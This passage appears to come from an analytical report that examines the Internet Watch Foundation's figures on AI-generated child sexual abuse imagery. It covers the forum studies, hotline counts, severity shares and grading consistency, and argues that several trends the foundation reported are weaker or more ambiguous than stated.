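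The AI-generated share of images may be rising. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the IWF found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (the annual report gives 4,586). The share has risen only if the number of photographs has grown more slowly.

The harm from wrong flags, if any, depends on what people do with them. If police gave a lower priority to every image flagged by the detector in the first row, they would push 4,950 photographs of real children down the queue to set aside 900 AI images. If a flag only prompted an analyst to look again, wrong flags would create some extra work. For child protection, a cautious detector that misses many AI images is therefore better than one that catches nearly all of them but also flags many photographs.

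Having a person recheck an image may be more useful than running a second piece of software. Tan and colleagues found that people and AI models mostly made mistakes on different images, while the four models tended to make the same mistakes. In 2023 the IWF expected police to need several detectors working together, perhaps each aimed at a different generator, but this would help only if the detectors failed on different images.

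## What the forum studies and yearly counts show

The IWF has two sets of figures on AI-generated abuse imagery, one from its two snapshot studies of a dark web forum and one from its hotline, the team that handles reports and searches for imagery year-round.

### Two months on one forum

The first study covered September 2023. The Internet Watch Foundation found 20,254 AI-generated images on the forum and selected the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal. The other 9,146 showed no children or were clearly lawful. Twelve analysts then graded the selected images, spending about 28 seconds on each.

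When the Internet Watch Foundation returned to the forum in March and April 2024, it found fewer images. This time it removed duplicates, and twelve analysts assessed all the remaining images in 130.5 hours, or about 39 seconds per image.

| | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images found | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108 | 12,148 |
| Criminal pseudo-photographs | 2,562 | 2,985 |
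| – Category A | 564 (22%) | 955 (32%) |
| – Category B | 559 (22%) | 22% |
| – Category C | 1,439 (56%) | 46% |
| Prohibited images | 416 | 527 |
| Not criminal | 8,130 | 8,636 |

Most of the images in both studies were not criminal. Of the 8,130 that analysts discounted in 2023, just over half (4,340) showed a child but no sexual activity. Another 1,634 were unrealistic images that did not qualify as prohibited, and 1,274 were outside the IWF's remit. The rest showed adults without sexual activity (492) or a figure who could have been an older teenager or an adult (390).

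Criminal images rose from 15% of everything posted in 2023 to 25% in 2024. Their share of the images assessed rose only from 27% to 29%, because in 2023 the analysts assessed only the images most likely to be criminal.

The IWF acknowledged weaknesses in both studies. They covered only one forum, whose users generally preferred less severe imagery and imagery of girls, and a few regular creators had posted many of the images in large batches.

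The batches matter most when comparing the two months. The IWF thought the rise in Category A, from 22% to 32%, could mean that the technology and its users had become better at complex scenes. That may be right, but ten percentage points of 2,985 is about 300 images, which one or two prolific posters could have supplied. The IWF noted that the regular creators had changed somewhat since the first study. The published study has no breakdown by poster, which would help to distinguish better technology from a change in who was posting.

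### What the 90% measures

The second study's figure of 90% for images that met the legal test of realism does not mean that 90% of the images were criminal, or that 90% of the criminal images were realistic. A reader could easily draw either conclusion because the IWF's press release, *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'* (2024), gave the number of criminal images in the sentence after the percentage.

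The 90% figure follows from the published counts. Of the 12,148 images assessed, 527 were prohibited images and 651 were unrealistic but lawful. The remaining 10,970 are 90% of the total. The same calculation for 2023 gives 82%, which matches the IWF's own figure.

The 10,970 images are all those that analysts assessed, including lawful pictures of children, pictures of adults and images outside the IWF's remit. Of these, 2,985 (about 27%) were criminal pseudo-photographs.

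The rise in the realistic share from 82% to 90% is weak evidence that AI images were becoming more realistic, although the IWF took it as a sign that they were. Among the criminal images, the realistic share was 86% in 2023 and 85% in 2024. The whole increase came from lawful images, which the two studies selected differently, because the first screened out the clearly lawful ones before grading. Realism probably did improve, judging by what analysts said.

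### What the hotline counted

The hotline's figures do not follow a steady upward line.

| Period | Realistic AI images | Realistic AI videos | Prohibited AI items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,050 | 13 | 581 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 82 |
| January–June 2026 | 6,310 | – | – |

For 2024, the Internet Watch Foundation published a combined total of 7,063 realistic images and videos, so the table's image count is that total minus the 13 videos. The prohibited items for 2025 are 81 images and one video.

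The totals vary slightly between publications, but not enough to affect any of the comparisons here. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) put the number of AI videos in 2025 at 3,440, three fewer than the later figure, and the IWF's combined total for 2024 and 2025 is 56 lower than the sum of its annual totals.

The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that realistic AI imagery rose 14% in 2025, from 7,063 items to 8,029. The increase came entirely from videos, which rose by 3,430, while still images fell by about 2,460, or 35%. If prohibited items are included, the overall increase was 6%.

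The IWF suggests that people may have switched from making images to making videos as video generators became more widely available. It does not record this, but its analysts say they have seen it. The explanation is plausible, although analysts could also have spent less time where people post still images.

The number of still images then rose again. In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025. bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reported 6,310, an increase of 40%. The figure covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites the Guardian. It should be compared with the 4,586 images of 2025, not the 8,029 images and videos.

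On that basis the increase was 38%. The reported 40% matches the slightly lower total for 2025 that Pandey gave. Both percentages understate the increase in the rate because they compare six months with twelve. The IWF was finding AI images about 2.8 times as fast as in 2025, but only about 1.8 times as fast as in 2024.

The growth rate also depends on whether one counts reports or items. According to the IWF, the hotline actioned 42 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2023, 193 in 2024 and 491 in 2025. Reports increased by 154% in 2025, while items increased by 14%. The average report held about 37 realistic items in 2024 and about 16 in 2025, so analysts were finding AI imagery in many more places but less of it in each.

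In July 2024 the IWF described the rise of AI-generated content over the previous year as "gradual and not exponential". In March 2026 its chief executive wrote that the "volume and severity" of AI imagery had "increased exponentially" since October 2023. The jump in videos makes "exponentially" understandable, but the word does not fit still images, which fell by a third in the middle of that period.

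### Is AI imagery more extreme?

In 2023 the IWF concluded that AI imagery was about as severe as other abuse imagery. Category A made up 22% of the criminal pseudo-photographs on the forum, compared with 20% of the criminal content it had found across the internet in 2022. For Category C the figures were 56% and 54%. But the forum's users preferred less severe imagery, so AI imagery elsewhere could well have been more severe.

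The best evidence that AI imagery is more extreme comes from video. The IWF reports that in 2025 its analysts placed 65% of AI videos in Category A, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The comparison is based on thousands of videos.

The size of the gap is much less certain. The Japan Times reported that 1,006 of the 1,286 AI videos found in the first half of 2025 (78%) were in Category A. The full-year count was 2,233 out of 3,443, which implies a share of only about 57% in the second half. AI videos were still more severe than other videos, but if the full-year figure for other videos applied to both halves, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 14.

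The figure for other videos also changes from year to year. IWF's *Analysis of Video Severity* reports that the number of criminal videos of all kinds rose by 50% in 2025, with increases of 29% in Category A, 14% in Category B and 214% in Category C. The page describes the category percentages as shares of the previous year's total, but such shares would add up to the overall 50%, and these add up to 257%. If they are growth rates for each category, Category A fell from about 51% of all criminal videos in 2024 to about 44% in 2025. Against the 2024 share, the gap for AI videos would have been about 14 points instead of 22.

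Some of that fall may not reflect a change in what people were posting online. The IWF also grades files from the police's Child Abuse Image Database, and it acknowledges that its video totals depend partly on which sets of files it reviews. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* reports that it assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the database in 2025. A different selection of police files could therefore make AI videos look more or less extreme by comparison.

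The IWF's grading method probably does not create the gap. Each video gets one grade, based on its most severe content, so a longer video has more chances to reach Category A. If AI videos are generally shorter than others, this rule understates their severity relative to other videos.

Still images are harder to interpret. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation placed 23% of criminal AI images in Category A, compared with 15% of other criminal images. But 64% of the AI images were in Category C, compared with 50% of the others. The remaining 13% of AI images and 35% of other images were in Category B.

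AI images were thus more likely than others to be in both the most severe category and the least severe one. Counting only Category A makes AI images look more extreme than others, but counting Categories A and B together makes them look less extreme, since the two categories account for 36% of AI images and 50% of the others.

The IWF's March 2026 report also called AI imagery "increasingly extreme", but the IWF's figures for still images suggest the opposite trend. Category A made up 33% of criminal AI images over 2024 and 2025 combined and 23% in 2025 alone, so the share must have been roughly 40% in 2024. This estimate is a little uncertain because the page with the two-year figure seems to have swapped the labels for images and videos in the non-AI figures beside it.

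If people who used to make Category A images had moved to video, the Category A share of still images would fall even though AI imagery as a whole was no milder. The combined figures for images and videos are consistent with this, at about 40% Category A in 2024 and 41% in 2025. The most severe material seems to have moved from still images to video, while its share of the total stayed roughly the same.

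AI images tend to show younger children. The most common age group in 2025 was 7 to 10, compared with 11 to 13 for other images. The IWF warns that the same child may appear many times in its data, because some creators make large sets of images of one child.

### How much depends on where analysts look

The 2024 forum study found 3,512 criminal images on one forum in one month. The hotline recorded 7,644 criminal AI items in all of 2024, a figure that excludes the forum study. The study's one-month count was therefore almost half the hotline's total for the year. If the hotline had worked through that forum every month, its 2024 total could have been several times higher with no increase in the number of images being made.

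In 2023, the IWF said that its searches generally concentrated on places known to hold large amounts of photographic abuse imagery, and that it might later look harder for AI imagery "in an effort to increase the statistics". It acknowledges that its totals for 2025 depend on where analysts searched and what the public reported. It does not publish how many hours it spends looking for AI imagery, so outsiders cannot work out how much analysts found per hour.

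The IWF said in 2023 that people were more likely to share AI imagery in large batches than almost any other type of content. Finding a few such batches can therefore change both the yearly total and the share in each category. It would help if the IWF also published severity by report or by set, so that a batch of 500 similar images did not count 500 times as much as a single image.

The hotline also cannot count imagery in private networks or imagery that its makers never share. Its figures measure how much AI imagery the IWF found, which may rise or fall for different reasons than the amount people make.

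### How consistent the grading is

To check its grading, the IWF has a five-person quality assurance team review assessments for accuracy and consistency. The team reports to a different director from the rest of the hotline. IWF's *Audits and inspections* also describes daily samples of analysts' work and an independent inspection every two years.

The most detailed public account is IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Inspection Report 2022* (2022), by a team under Sir Mark Hedley, a retired High Court judge. The inspectors were satisfied with overall consistency and reported that quality assurance staff intervened in 8% to 10% of decisions, mostly over technical errors. They also found that judging adolescents' ages remained difficult, and reported that staff generally thought there was sometimes "room for more than one reasonable view".

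This intervention rate is reassuring about the IWF's ordinary work, but it doesn't measure how often analysts agree, because a checker reviewing a colleague's decision may accept a grade they would not have chosen themselves. Neither the inspection report nor the IWF's methodology page gives a figure for how often analysts agree when they grade separately. The inspection also took place in November 2022, before the IWF had received its first reports of AI imagery, so it could not test the judgements about realism that analysts later found difficult.

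Disagreement matters most at the bottom of Category C, because moving that boundary changes the percentage in every category. Earlier inspectors worried that analysts were too cautious there, but the 2022 team found them much more confident about acting on borderline images. If analysts act on more of these images, Category A's share falls even if the imagery stays the same.

In the second forum study, many images were close to the legal boundary. Analysts judged 2,980 of the lawful images to be sexually exploitative, meaning that they had some sexual element but did not meet the criminal threshold. If analysts had classed 300 of those as indecent pseudo-photographs, the Category A share would have been 29% instead of 32%.

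### What the missing images could change

The Internet Watch Foundation acknowledged again in March 2026 that the true numbers may be higher than its totals because of its recording rule, and it is very likely right. But an undercount affects trends only if analysts miss a different proportion of images each year, and it affects severity shares only if the missed images differ in severity from the recorded ones.

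Analysts probably miss a larger proportion of AI images than they used to, because the images now have fewer visible faults. This could explain some of the fall in still images in 2025, though it would take a big change to explain all of it. If analysts recorded 90% of the AI images they saw in 2024, they would have had to record only about 59% in 2025 for the real number to have stayed the same.

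The missed images probably differ in severity as well. The most convincing AI images tend to show one person, and such images may be more likely to fall into Category C. If so, analysts miss the less severe images more often, and the published Category A share for AI images is too high.

That would not necessarily remove the difference between AI imagery and the rest. If 43% of the missed AI videos were in Category A, the same share as for non-AI videos, the combined share for recorded and missed AI videos would still be above 43%, however many were missed. The gap would close only if the missed videos were less severe than non-AI videos. For example, if analysts missed as many AI videos as they recorded, no more than about 21% of the missed ones could be in Category A for the gap to close.
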